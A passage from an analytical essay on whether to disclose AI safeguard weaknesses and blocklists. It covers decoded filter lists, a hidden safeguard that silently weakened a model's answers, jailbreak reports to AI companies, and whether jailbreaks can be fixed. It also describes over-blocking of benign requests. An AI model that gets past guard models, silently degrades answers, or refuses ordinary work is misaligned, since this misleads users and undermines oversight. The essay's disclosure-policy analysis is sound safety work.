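The DNA case is much weaker evidence about pressure, because Diggans's first reaction to Microsoft's approach was gratitude, and the software developers helped build the patches without having to be threatened. When a developer is reluctant, giving ten vetted experts the details changes little unless the experts are allowed to announce that the flaw remains unfixed. A non-disclosure agreement can allow that announcement while still protecting the method.

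A decision to withhold also needs a review date. Publishing a finding can become harmless once the developer has fixed the flaw, every attacker already knows about it, or newer models have made it irrelevant. The provision for releasing the toxin data when the risk subsides is useful, but a fixed schedule would make it stronger. It would also help if the reviewer had no stake in the decision. A bug bounty's confidentiality terms don't meet that standard when they let the company whose safeguard failed decide how long the finding stays secret.

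## Whether the public is entitled to know what is blocked

The strongest reason to withhold a jailbreak is that it could help somebody build a weapon. A list of what a safeguard blocks seldom carries that risk, but some developers still keep it secret for security, because anyone who knows the rules can look for ways around them. Their critics see each entry as a decision about what other people may read or say, and think the people affected should be able to inspect it and object.

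Both the customers who buy a filter and the people who use it want to know what it blocks. The owner of a blocked website has an interest too, but may never learn that readers can't reach the site. Researchers have been exposing blocklists for more than 25 years, and the results give some idea of which lists are safe to publish.

### Cyber Patrol and the copyright exemption

Parents bought the program Cyber Patrol to keep children away from unsuitable websites, and its maker encrypted the list of sites it blocked. In March 2000, two programmers in Sweden and Canada published an essay on how they had decoded the list (Jansson and Skala 2000). The essay included excerpts from the list and a program that let other people decode it. They published it mainly for political reasons, to expose any hidden agenda behind the product and encourage debate about filtering software.

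The encryption was easy to break because its key had only 256 possible values. The decrypted list held the numerical addresses of blocked computers in readable form and the names of individual pages as hashes. Jansson and Skala hashed likely page names and looked for matches, as later researchers did with AI blocklists. Jansson and Skala thought no filter company could prevent this, because it can't ask the owners of objectionable sites to choose names that are hard to guess.

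The method also produced mistakes. Cyber Patrol's hashes were so short that each one matched many different names. When no likely name matched, the decoding program picked the most plausible string that fit, which was sometimes gibberish. Anyone who publishes a list recovered in this way should mark the doubtful entries, or they may accuse a company of blocking a page it never listed.

Much of the list matched what parents had bought the filter to block. Jansson and Skala tried a few of the numerical addresses in a browser, and almost all led to pornography. But the list also contained personal home pages at Iowa State University, filed under headings such as "Intolerance" and "Alcohol & Tobacco". According to Wikipedia, the essay also pointed out harmless sites blocked for no visible reason. Four of the filter's 16 categories were named only "reserved". Parents could not change these four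 settings, and two were permanently on.

The program also recovered passwords, so a child could use it to switch off the filter. Jansson and Skala had packaged a safeguard's contents together with a working attack on it, although critics of the list needed only the contents.

Microsystems Software, which made Cyber Patrol, and its parent company, Mattel, sued within days. The two programmers agreed to a settlement, and Judge Harrington (2000), in *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online AB*, permanently barred them from publishing the program. The order did not mention the essay. Harrington added that parents have a right to screen out ideas that could corrupt their children. That right is a good reason to let parents see the list of blocked sites, since parents who can't read it are leaving the screening to the company.

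The settlement could not stop other people from decoding lists. In the preceding weeks, Peacefire, a group that opposed filtering, had done much the same to two other products, X-Stop and I-Gear, according to its report in Linux Today, "Cyber Patrol sues codebreakers (the AP story is *wrong*)".

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 posed a larger legal threat. It prohibited people in the United States from breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, but let the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000) announced two, one of which covered lists of websites blocked by filtering software. Within days, three US websites had re-posted the Cyber Patrol program, according to the timeline in *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online, et al*, kept by the civil-liberties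 group EPIC. However, the exemption protected only people who decoded a list, and did not legalise distributing the tools for doing so.

When the exemption came up for renewal, Finkelstein argued in *Plea For A DMCA Exemption* that people needed the lists as evidence. Decoded entries had been important in lawsuits over filters in public libraries, including one in Loudoun County, Virginia, and researchers could hardly study a filter's errors without seeing what it blocked. Some people objected that exposing a list would do social harm by telling readers where to find pornography. Finkelstein answered in *Censorware DMCA Exemption Reply Comment* that filter companies themselves handed out the addresses of sex sites their competitors had failed to block, as marketing. This is a strong answer where the sites are legal, since the companies evidently did not consider the addresses dangerous.

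The exemption renewed in 2003 was narrower because the U.S. Copyright Office excluded lists used only to protect computers and networks from damage, such as the addresses of sites that spread viruses. The law thus gave the public access to lists used to control what people read, but not to those used only to keep their machines safe. This version ran until October 2006, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Librarian of Congress did not renew it.

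### Lists of illegal sites

Finkelstein's answer does not work for a list of websites that show the sexual abuse of children. Each address leads to a record of a crime, and each new viewer adds to the harm done to the victim.

The British telephone company BT built a system called Cleanfeed to keep its customers away from such sites. In 2005 Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed that customers could use Cleanfeed to find the sites it blocked, even though BT had never released the list. Cleanfeed first diverted all traffic for any numerical address that hosted a listed page, then checked whether the customer had asked for that page. By sending specially prepared messages to many addresses, a customer could see which ones BT diverted, and then look up the websites hosted there.

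Clayton published the method and some results from BT's system. The method exposed a weakness, and BT could change its equipment so that the method revealed less. Publishing the list itself would have been much worse, because BT could not have made the addresses harmless again. The study also showed that keeping a list secret does not help much if people can use the blocking system to find out what is on it.

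In 2014 an anonymous researcher published an entire secret blocklist from the BPjM, a German agency that protects young people from harmful media. The agency had kept the list since 2005 for search engines and router makers to use. Motherboard's *Germany Is Threatening the New Geocities Over a Secret Censorship List* explains that the researcher copied the hashed list from a router, recovered the addresses by hashing guesses and comparing them with the list, and posted the results on Neocities, a free web host. The list had at least about 3,000 addresses, including those of sites that distributed child pornography.

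German media regulators sent Neocities a polite letter asking it to remove the list. The letter did not threaten legal action, but Kyle Drake, who ran Neocities, feared that Germany would block all 22,700-plus of its sites because of this one. He took the list down for the time being and publicised the letter. By then people had copied the list to other websites, so removing it had almost no effect.

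The leak supported both the agency's critics and its officials. Drake thought the list proved that the agency was blocking sites that had nothing to do with protecting children. According to the leaker, Germany offered the owners of such sites no legal way to challenge the list. Lawyers had asked to see it, but the courts had refused on the grounds that disclosure would give people a concentrated list of illegal sites. The leak made such a list public. Nobody can say how many people used it to look for abuse images, but it made the search permanently easier.

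The researcher could have made the case against the agency by publishing only a short list of wrongly blocked sites, the total number of entries on the blocklist and a rough breakdown by type. Sorting the entries would have been difficult, since opening some of the sites could be a crime, but organisations that legally handle reports of abuse images could have helped. The agency shares the blame because it sent a weakly protected list to equipment in people's homes and allowed no independent check, though one might have made a leak seem unnecessary.

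A later German blocklist is less dangerous to reveal. Internet providers and copyright holders set up the CUII, a private body that identifies websites it believes infringe copyright and has its members block them without a court order. It does not publish the addresses. According to Lina's *Exposing the CUII*, even the national network regulator is not told about mirror domains, which are extra addresses for a site already on the list. In 2021 critics started a website, cuiiliste.de, to rebuild the list from reports by the public. The rebuilt list does point readers to pirated films, but the operators of such sites want visitors, so the sites are usually easy to find anyway. The benefit of checking a private body that acts without a judge probably outweighs the harm from additional piracy.

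### Words blocked by AI products and chat apps

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of 1,170 hashed words in GitHub's Copilot. Copilot would not respond to text containing these words or produce them. NYU reported that the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. A programmer typing a list of countries could have seen the suggestions stop at "Israel" and mistaken the block for a bug.

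Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to save GitHub from embarrassment more than to shield users from offensive text. That is a legitimate business aim, but users could not have inferred it from the usual explanation that a filter blocks abuse. NYU's report includes no response from GitHub. It is hard to think of any harm the list could do, since anyone who wants to write a slur already knows the word and could misspell it to get round the filter without seeing the list.

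Stable Diffusion's image filter had the opposite problem. Its makers had no reason to hide that it blocked nudity, but they had not documented that this "safety filter" ignored violence. Rando and colleagues disclosed the gap at almost no risk.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, regularly publishes the keywords that Chinese chat apps censor. Some apps contain the list, and the group extracts it from the software. WeChat filters messages on its own servers, so the researchers send test messages between accounts and record which ones fail to arrive. Many of the blocked terms concern political topics, such as the suppression of the 1989 protests in Beijing.

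When the Citizen Lab publishes a filter's blocked keywords, it helps people evade the filter, which is a benefit to its readers. Helping evasion is therefore an objection to disclosure only if the block is justified. People cannot judge whether a rule is justified without seeing it, so a developer who keeps a blocklist secret for security is also asking the public to trust that every entry belongs there.

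### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic hid a safeguard in Fable 5 that weakened the model's answers about frontier AI development. The safeguard had no word list to decode, and only the system card mentioned it. In the launch announcement, Anthropic named three kinds of request that would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another one). It promised to tell users whenever this happened.

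*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted the next day, quotes the original passage in full. The passage gave as examples software for training large models across many machines and AI chip design. Anthropic expected the measure to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it did not want to speed up rivals whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, and that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. It later told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that national security was a further reason, because foreign adversaries might use Claude to get more out of their own chips.

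Anthropic had therefore published the rule, though not prominently, and concealed each use of it. The essay's author asked friends who worked on AI safety, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that others feared academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly.

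Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had complained to his followers that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Making the block visible did not address this complaint. Willison welcomed that change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

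Since the change, people who use Anthropic's apps get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice that they have been switched. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a coded reason by default, according to Anthropic's revised system card. Users can also report a block they think is mistaken.

### Whether hiding a block makes it work better

Anthropic defended its original reasoning while apologising. With a visible safeguard, attackers can see whether each attempt has succeeded, so they can keep adjusting a request until it gets through. To withstand this, the developer needs a broader safeguard, which takes longer to build and blocks more innocent users. An invisible safeguard can be narrower because attackers get no clear signal. Anthropic had chosen invisibility so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives, and it warned that false positives would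 rise after the change.

The first step of this argument is sound, because notices do help attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute's method for finding universal jailbreaks adjusts prompts according to whether the guard model has flagged them. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge the quality of the answers, which is slower. Suppose the normal model solves 60% of a certain kind of problem and the weakened one solves 40%. An attacker who knows these rates would need about 50 scored attempts to tell which version was answering, and would still be wrong about 8% of the time. With a notice, one attempt is enough, so testing 10,000 variations of a prompt would take 10,000 attempts instead of about 500,000.

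A well-funded rival could perhaps afford this, but a university researcher who wanted to know whether the model's performance was being limited could not. Concealment may also be hard to maintain. Early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which Anthropic described as apparent distress, though the released version did not increase such distress. But a rival who had never seen the model at full strength would have trouble recognising a subtle decline. Keeping the safeguard secret would probably have delayed capable adversaries without stopping them.

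The claim about false positives is also plausible. One reader of the essay reported that, after the change, Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader would not otherwise have noticed, because the quality of the work stayed high.

But if a safeguard is hidden, nobody outside the company can count its false positives. Outsiders couldn't have checked Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic or found out how many of those requests were innocent. Users couldn't have complained about a block they didn't know about, so Anthropic would have lost the kind of reports that had helped it correct earlier guard models. It could also have widened the safeguard later without anybody noticing. Mistakes are much easier to correct when users can see them. The day after the launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?"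 and got an answer from the older model. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that notices help attackers but argues that Anthropic miscounted the people affected by hidden blocks, who include everyone who suspects they have been blocked. If a company sends 10,000 requests and Anthropic silently weakens the answers to 0.03% of them, only three answers are worse, but the company has reason to doubt all 10,000. If a visible safeguard blocks ten times as many, an older model answers those 30 requests and the company knows that the other 9,970 answers are genuine. For most customers the visible safeguard is clearly better, even with many more false positives.

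Visible blocks also make tests of the model more informative. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the same model without the extra safeguards scored 88%. Anthropic could report that Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the attempts, which explains much of the difference. If the safeguard had been silent, an outside tester would have seen only a lower score and might have concluded that the model was less capable.

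*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why Anthropic did not hide its blocks on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak could do more damage. Anthropic's explanation suggests that it had taken the time to make those safeguards robust enough to be visible. If so, secrecy partly made up for unfinished work on the hidden safeguards, and users bore the consequences of the early release.

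Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the exact boundary of a guard model private. They have a much weaker case for hiding that a block has happened, because the user pays for an answer and receives a deliberately bad one that looks like a real attempt. If immediate notices made a safeguard unworkable, a developer could instead send each customer a monthly count of weakened answers. An attacker would learn little from the total, but an honest customer would learn whether any answers had been weakened. The customer might still have relied on bad answers for a month, so a monthly count would be a poor substitute for immediate notices in work where mistakes are dangerous.

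### Rules that developers publish

A developer can avoid many of these disputes by publishing the rules before anyone has to extract them. In July 2026 Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which sort requests by how much they would help attackers compared with defenders.

Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, are at one extreme. Penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, falls under "high-risk dual use". Anthropic acknowledges that this is ordinary professional work, but blocks it until it can better tell who is asking. Anthropic generally means to allow lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but the safety margin still blocks a large share of it. It regards routine tasks such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs as benign, so any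 block on them is likely to be a mistake.

Publishing the policy on what is blocked gives users a standard to cite. A security analyst whose log files trigger the safeguard can show that Anthropic never meant to block that kind of work. Penetration testers can learn before paying that Fable 5 is the wrong tool for them, and critics can argue about the policy without first establishing what it is.

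The list gives attackers some information too. It names subjects that the cybersecurity guard models do not cover, including scams, cheating in games and automated purchases of tickets or other items. Anthropic blocks some of these by other means and does not say which. But an attacker could get the same information with a few requests, and knowing that ransomware is forbidden does not reveal how to phrase a request for it that gets past the guard model.

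Users can't always tell from published rules what is blocked. One of Anthropic's rules blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so what it blocks depends on what competitors have released. Anthropic also says that the guard models may change with experience.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, covers much more ground in less detail. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, including when they should refuse, and gives examples. Readers can use it to judge whether a refusal was a mistake or followed policy. It is less useful for explaining a block by a separate guard model, because it mainly describes the behaviour of the model itself. Anthropic's narrower list is the better example to follow for that purpose. The hidden safeguard would have caused much less trouble if Anthropic had described it in the same way at launch.

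### Policies and directories

The cases support a distinction between a list that reveals a policy and a list that is a directory of harmful material. The test is whether the list would still be dangerous if the safeguard no longer existed. Copilot's 1,170 words, the concepts from Stable Diffusion's filter and the keywords from Chinese chat apps would pose no danger, but the addresses of websites showing child abuse would be as harmful as before.

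People affected by a list of what an AI system blocks should normally be able to read it, and a researcher who recovers the list can publish it without waiting for the developer's permission. People rarely need the complete text to evade a block, so the usual argument for secrecy, that knowing the rule helps people evade it, is weak here. A developer who wants to keep the list secret should have to explain what a reader could do with it that they couldn't already do after a few test requests.

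Nobody should publish a list of abuse sites, even if many entries are mistakes. The public is still entitled to know that the list exists, who compiles it, roughly what it contains and how to challenge an entry. An independent inspector should be able to read all of it. The same would apply to a guard model's list of obscure chemicals or virus sequences, since the entries could show someone where to start.

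Many blocklists mix illegal sites with sites that arguably should not be blocked. The BPjM list did, so the right approach was to separate the entries. Cyber Patrol's list is harder to classify. It was a directory of pornography, but the material was legal for adults, and those who most needed protection from it were the children whose parents had bought the filter. Publishing the list was justified, but publishing the password tool with it was not. The CUII's list is also a directory, but its sites, which may be unlawful, do far less harm than sites that show abuse. The lack of court oversight makes the case for publishing it stronger than the case against.

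Clayton's work on Cleanfeed does not fit the distinction, because he published a way to extract a directory. Coordinated disclosure suits that work better, as it does other weaknesses that an operator can fix. Fable 5's invisible safeguard does not fit the distinction either, since Anthropic had disclosed its policy and there was no directory to protect. Users needed to know when Anthropic had applied the policy to them, which they could not have learned from a published list.

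## Whether developers fix what they are told about

Reporting a weakness to the developer before anyone else protects the public only if the developer then fixes it. The report may never reach anyone who can act on it, or the people it reaches may see no reason to hurry, or they may try to fix the weakness and fail. A better reporting channel helps when reports don't reach the right people, and a deadline helps when the developer is slow, but neither helps much when nobody knows how to fix the weakness.

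Researchers have data on thousands of patches for ordinary software. There is much less evidence on AI safeguards, mainly a survey of company policies, a few researchers' accounts of what happened to their reports, and some experiments on repair.

### Publication and the speed of patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security firm SecurityFocus to test whether publishing a flaw makes the vendor patch it sooner. They estimated that, among vendors that had not yet released a patch, publication multiplied the chance of a release at any given moment by nearly two and a half.

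Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw that is still secret. The vendor would patch half of such flaws within about ten weeks. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about four weeks.

The main weakness of any study that compares published and unpublished flaws is that researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. They may publish mainly minor flaws, which vendors would have been slow to fix anyway, or flaws they already expect to be patched soon. The comparison then partly reflects the researchers' choices. Arora and colleagues found that vendors respond faster to severe flaws, so any link between severity and publication could distort the result.

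The problem is visible in their shared data set, which covers flaws from 2001 to 2003. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the data and found that published flaws had stayed unpatched longer than private ones. It suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. But after adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer on average, or 63% longer in a revised model.

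However, the blog's interpretation of its results seems wrong. In the kind of statistical model it used, a positive number means that patches arrive sooner. The numbers for severe flaws and open-source software are positive, as expected, but so is the number for private reporting. Unless that variable was labelled the wrong way round, the 35% means that privately reported flaws were more likely to be patched on any given day. For a flaw of average severity, the estimate also changes direction, with private reports doing better in 2001 and 2002 and worse in 2003. The reanalysis is therefore poor support for the original finding, although it doesn't refute it.

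A later study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined only flaws that attackers had exploited, 473 in total. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, it found that releasing exploit code before a patch existed did not make companies fix flaws faster. The study concerned corporate network security, so it may reveal more about the companies that install patches than about the vendors that write them.

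Publication probably sped up patches in the early 2000s, by an uncertain amount. But supporters of coordinated disclosure mostly rely on the threat of publication, and the best evidence about that comes from Project Zero.

### Project Zero's record

Project Zero, the Google team with the 90-day deadline, last updated its overall figures on 29 July 2025. Of 2,131 flaws reported under the deadline, it had published 95 without a patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed in time. Since February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day grace period, vendors have fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% during that period.

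These percentages slightly overstate vendors' performance, because they include recent reports that vendors still had time to fix and appear to leave out flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021, and vendors had declined to fix 14 of them (3.7%).

The team's public log for 2026 is less favourable. By 3 November, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports. Vendors had closed 37 of them on time and three more within the two-week grace period, for a total of 87%. Six were still open. The sample is small, and most of the open flaws were in Google's own products.

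Vendors also seem to pace their work to fit the deadline. Of the 46 reports in the log, they closed 15 within 30 days and another 15 between day 70 and day 90, though some of the later 15 may have been waiting for a scheduled monthly update. At these speeds, more than half of the reports would have missed the 60-day deadline that Project Zero will adopt in February 2027, but if vendors do work towards the deadline, many could probably go faster.

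Project Zero has no comparison group and can only compare vendors with their own past, so it cannot show how much of the improvement the deadline caused. Before the deadline, many fixes took more than six months. Afterwards, one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. The deadline probably helped, given the size of the change, but software companies were also improving their security work for other reasons over the same years.

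Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of those without deadlines. Part of its success may therefore have come from delaying fixes for problems other researchers reported. If every researcher set a deadline, vendors could not prioritize every report, and the average gain would be smaller. The team also sends unusually thorough reports, often with a suggested patch, and mostly to large companies. Microsoft, Apple and Google received nearly two-thirds of the reports Schoen counted. A small AI company with no security team may respond differently.

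Even a fix made on time can take a while to reach users. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* records the date of each fix separately from the date when the first known device received it. Samsung fixed one flaw on 7 October 2025, but the first phone known to have the fix got it three weeks later. For about half of the flaws in the log, the date when a device first received the fix is unknown.

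### Whether AI developers answer

Some AI companies rule out jailbreak reports in advance. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) surveyed 264 AI vendors. Only 11 of the vendors' policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model theft accepted reports of that. Companies seem more willing to accept reports of harm to themselves and their customers than of harm that a user might do to somebody else.

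The companies gave various reasons for refusing reports about how their models behave. Some regarded the behaviour as expected, or saw no measurable effect on security. Meta cited problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI described some issues as ones that "cannot be fixed directly", and GitHub accepted a low risk to keep its product usable. A few of these reasons are sound for trivial reports, but a company can't know whether a jailbreak is trivial until somebody reads the report.

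About 65% of the policies that mention AI give a definite time for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that don't. Piao and colleagues did not measure whether the companies kept to these times.

The most detailed record of what happens in practice comes from one researcher who reported the same kind of jailbreak to three companies. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes writing to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, without getting meaningful feedback. He could find no other route for reporting a jailbreak, so he looked up the addresses of individual safety researchers on Anthropic's papers and wrote to them. One answered, received a detailed report, and promised to pass it to the right teams.

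OpenAI responded much better. Rivasseau filled in its content-reporting form on 20 May and received useful replies within days. He sent a full transcript, and OpenAI's support staff forwarded the findings to the people responsible. He reported the problem to Google twice on the same day through the reporting function in its Gemini chatbot, with details and screenshots, and received no reply.

The two companies that were slow to answer or silent may still have acted. By 5 June, the Gemini model that Rivasseau had tested appeared to give shorter and less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which no longer let users switch off its step-by-step reasoning, a change Rivasseau had recommended as the easiest way to stop the attack. He would like to think that his report played a part but acknowledges that developers were already moving in that direction. Neither company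 confirmed a connection, and he records no fix by OpenAI, the only company that had answered promptly.

Other reports seem never to have been answered by a person. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that he used the address that xAI's bounty rules give for problems with its models. His email included redacted screenshots as evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon.

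Being well known helps an organisation get developers' attention but doesn't ensure that they fix what it reports. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers and has personal contacts at others. The companies listen to it, but they dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update a safeguard, and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

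These accounts probably make the companies look worse than they are. A researcher whose report led to a quick repair has less reason to write about it, and one who signed a confidentiality agreement may not be allowed to. But reporting channels may be getting more crowded. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes how the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely used software, stopped taking submissions for a time because of a flood of AI-generated reports. A general address for user safety could easily have the same problem, and a serious jailbreak report could go unread.

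### Google's case against a jailbreak programme

Google, a leading practitioner of coordinated disclosure for other people's software, announced a programme in October 2025 that pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its own AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks do not qualify. Google said it wanted the programme to attract reports of security flaws and abuse, and that a reward scheme was the wrong format for "content-related issues". It asked people to report those inside the product, where the report can include the model, the conversation and other technical details.

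One of its arguments is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who uses it. This distinguishes jailbreaks from attacks in which a stranger reads somebody's email, and it is a fair reason to treat a jailbreak that produces a rude joke as minor. The argument fails when a jailbreak produces help with weapons, because the victims would be people outside the session.

Google also objects that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Even if this is true, the people working on the problem need examples, so the objection is a better argument against promising a fix within 90 days than against accepting the report.

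Google's rules are more persuasive on how much a jailbreak adds. Google (2023) excludes harmful uses of an AI product if people can already do the same thing with other tools, for example if the answer to a dangerous question is already online. This rule would remove many unimportant reports from a jailbreak programme without excluding the serious ones.

Google's present tools don't provide a proper way to report jailbreaks, though it could offer one without paying for reports. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools, they got no acknowledgement and could not find out whether anyone had acted. A form for reporting unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Rivasseau's two unanswered reports are consistent with their experience. A form that accepts a description of the method, gives the report a number and sends it to a specialist would meet most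 of the criticism.

### Whether a jailbreak can be fixed

Some weaknesses in a safeguard are ordinary engineering mistakes, and developers can fix them completely. When Anthropic's software kept delivering text after a guard model had flagged it, the engineers only had to make the software stop the delivery. Removing the option to switch off a model's reasoning is a similar repair. It blocked the form of the attack that Rivasseau had reported, though he warns that the method might still get past guard models.

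Most jailbreaks are harder to fix because they exploit what a model has failed to learn. The developer has to teach the model to recognise a kind of request, and such requests can always be phrased in ways the developer has not seen.

Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer can block jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They gave a language model one example of each jailbreak strategy, had it write many similar prompts, and trained a guard model to block them. The best version cut the success rate of further prompts using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered strategies that the guard model had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

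Suppose a jailbreak originally worked in 48% of attempts. A 240-fold reduction would bring that down to 0.2%, which is close to a complete repair. But after a 15-fold reduction, an altered version would still work in 3.2% of attempts, and someone who tried it 30 times independently would have about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could reduce that risk by closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the guard model, provided the attacker can't easily open new ones.

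These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave against Google's claim that repairs require long-term work. They also show why a company might hesitate to call such a jailbreak fixed. The experiment used known strategies, and the altered versions did not come from an attacker who could study the new guard model and adapt to it.

Later work suggests that such attackers do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The study did not test the method from *Rapid Response*, so that paper's figures may hold up better, but it would be unwise to assume so.

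In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described how to automatically generate strings of text that made chatbots answer forbidden requests. They told the affected companies before publishing. *Wired* reported that the companies blocked the examples in the paper but had not found a way to stop such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

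A company in that position could truthfully announce that it had blocked everything in the report even though the weakness remained. The same ambiguity about what counts as a fix may explain why Anthropic described the Inception jailbreak as resolved, although a researcher later found that the same prompts worked. Alternatively, Anthropic may have fixed the weakness and it returned in a later model.

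### Why repairs block harmless requests

Retraining a guard model to stop a jailbreak can also make it block more harmless requests. The training examples may share features that have nothing to do with harm, and the guard model learns those too. If a jailbreak disguises its requests as fiction, for example, training on hundreds of examples of it may lead the guard model to block harmless fiction. The developer can counter this by adding harmless stories to the training data, but only if it correctly guesses which harmless requests are at risk.

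Even a small increase in wrongly blocked requests matters because harmless requests greatly outnumber attacks. A service might handle a million requests a day, of which 100 use a newly reported jailbreak. If the developer retrains its guard model, the new version might stop 95 of the 100 but also block an extra 0.1% of harmless requests. It would then turn away about 1,000 more harmless requests each day to stop 95 attacks. The developer should probably accept this if the attacks could help somebody make a chemical weapon. If they only produce insults or pirated song lyrics, it would be reasonable not to fix the jailbreak.

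The trade-off gives developers a legitimate reason to take longer than a software vendor would. They need to test the new guard model on ordinary traffic before releasing it. A deadline that leaves no time for this testing could lead developers to rush out a block that they would have to loosen when customers complained. It is more realistic to ask for a temporary block within days and a more precise one within weeks.

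### Copies that no developer can update

The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded. A guard model doesn't solve this, because it is a separate program that users can choose not to run. Users with some technical skill can also retrain the main model to stop refusing.

A report about an open-weight model can still be useful. Companies that offer the model through their own websites can switch to a corrected version or add a guard model, which protects against misuse by people who rely on those services. The developer can also learn from the report before releasing a successor. But the time it takes to release a corrected version is a poor measure of safety for open-weight models, since people who want to misuse the model are the least likely to install the corrected version.

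### Records that would settle the question

No AI developer publishes a record of jailbreak reports that outsiders could analyse as they can Project Zero's log. The most useful thing to publish would be the time from each report to a verified fix. The record should also give the dates when the company acknowledged the report, reproduced the jailbreak and first restricted it. A long wait for acknowledgement would suggest that the company wasn't checking reports promptly. If the delay came later, the company could explain whether it was slow to act or the fix was difficult.

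Someone other than the developer should test the fix on prompts held back from the original report and state how often the jailbreak worked before and after. If it worked on 40 of 50 prompts before the fix and none afterwards, the fix clearly helped, but the jailbreak's true success rate could still be nearly 6%. Reporting how often the safeguard blocked harmless requests before and after would also show how much the fix inconvenienced ordinary users.

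Companies could publish most of this without helping attackers. Willis describes Project Zero's early announcements, which leave out the technical details, as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Attackers already know that large AI models have jailbreaks, so learning that one more exists would not help them much. For a severe jailbreak, the company could delay the announcement until a temporary block was in place.

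Such a record would still not prove that deadlines make companies fix jailbreaks faster, because researchers might set shorter deadlines for jailbreaks that are easier to fix. If the industry creates a clearinghouse for reports, the clearinghouse could test the effect by randomly assigning a 30-day deadline to half of the minor jailbreaks and a 90-day deadline to the rest. About 40 repaired jailbreaks would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Arora and colleagues estimated for publication. Detecting a 50% increase in the daily chance of a fix would take about 190. The experiment should exclude jailbreaks that could help somebody build a weapon, because no experiment would justify giving a company an extra 60 days to fix one.

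## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a weakness may make the developer fix it sooner, but it also tells attackers about it before the fix is ready. Researchers have argued about this trade-off for decades and have measured parts of it for ordinary software, but little of it for AI safeguards.

### When secrecy protects a defence

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain how the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" and the military maxim "loose lips sink ships" could both be right. He started from two possible effects of any disclosure. It may reveal a weakness to attackers who would otherwise have missed it, and it may help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it.

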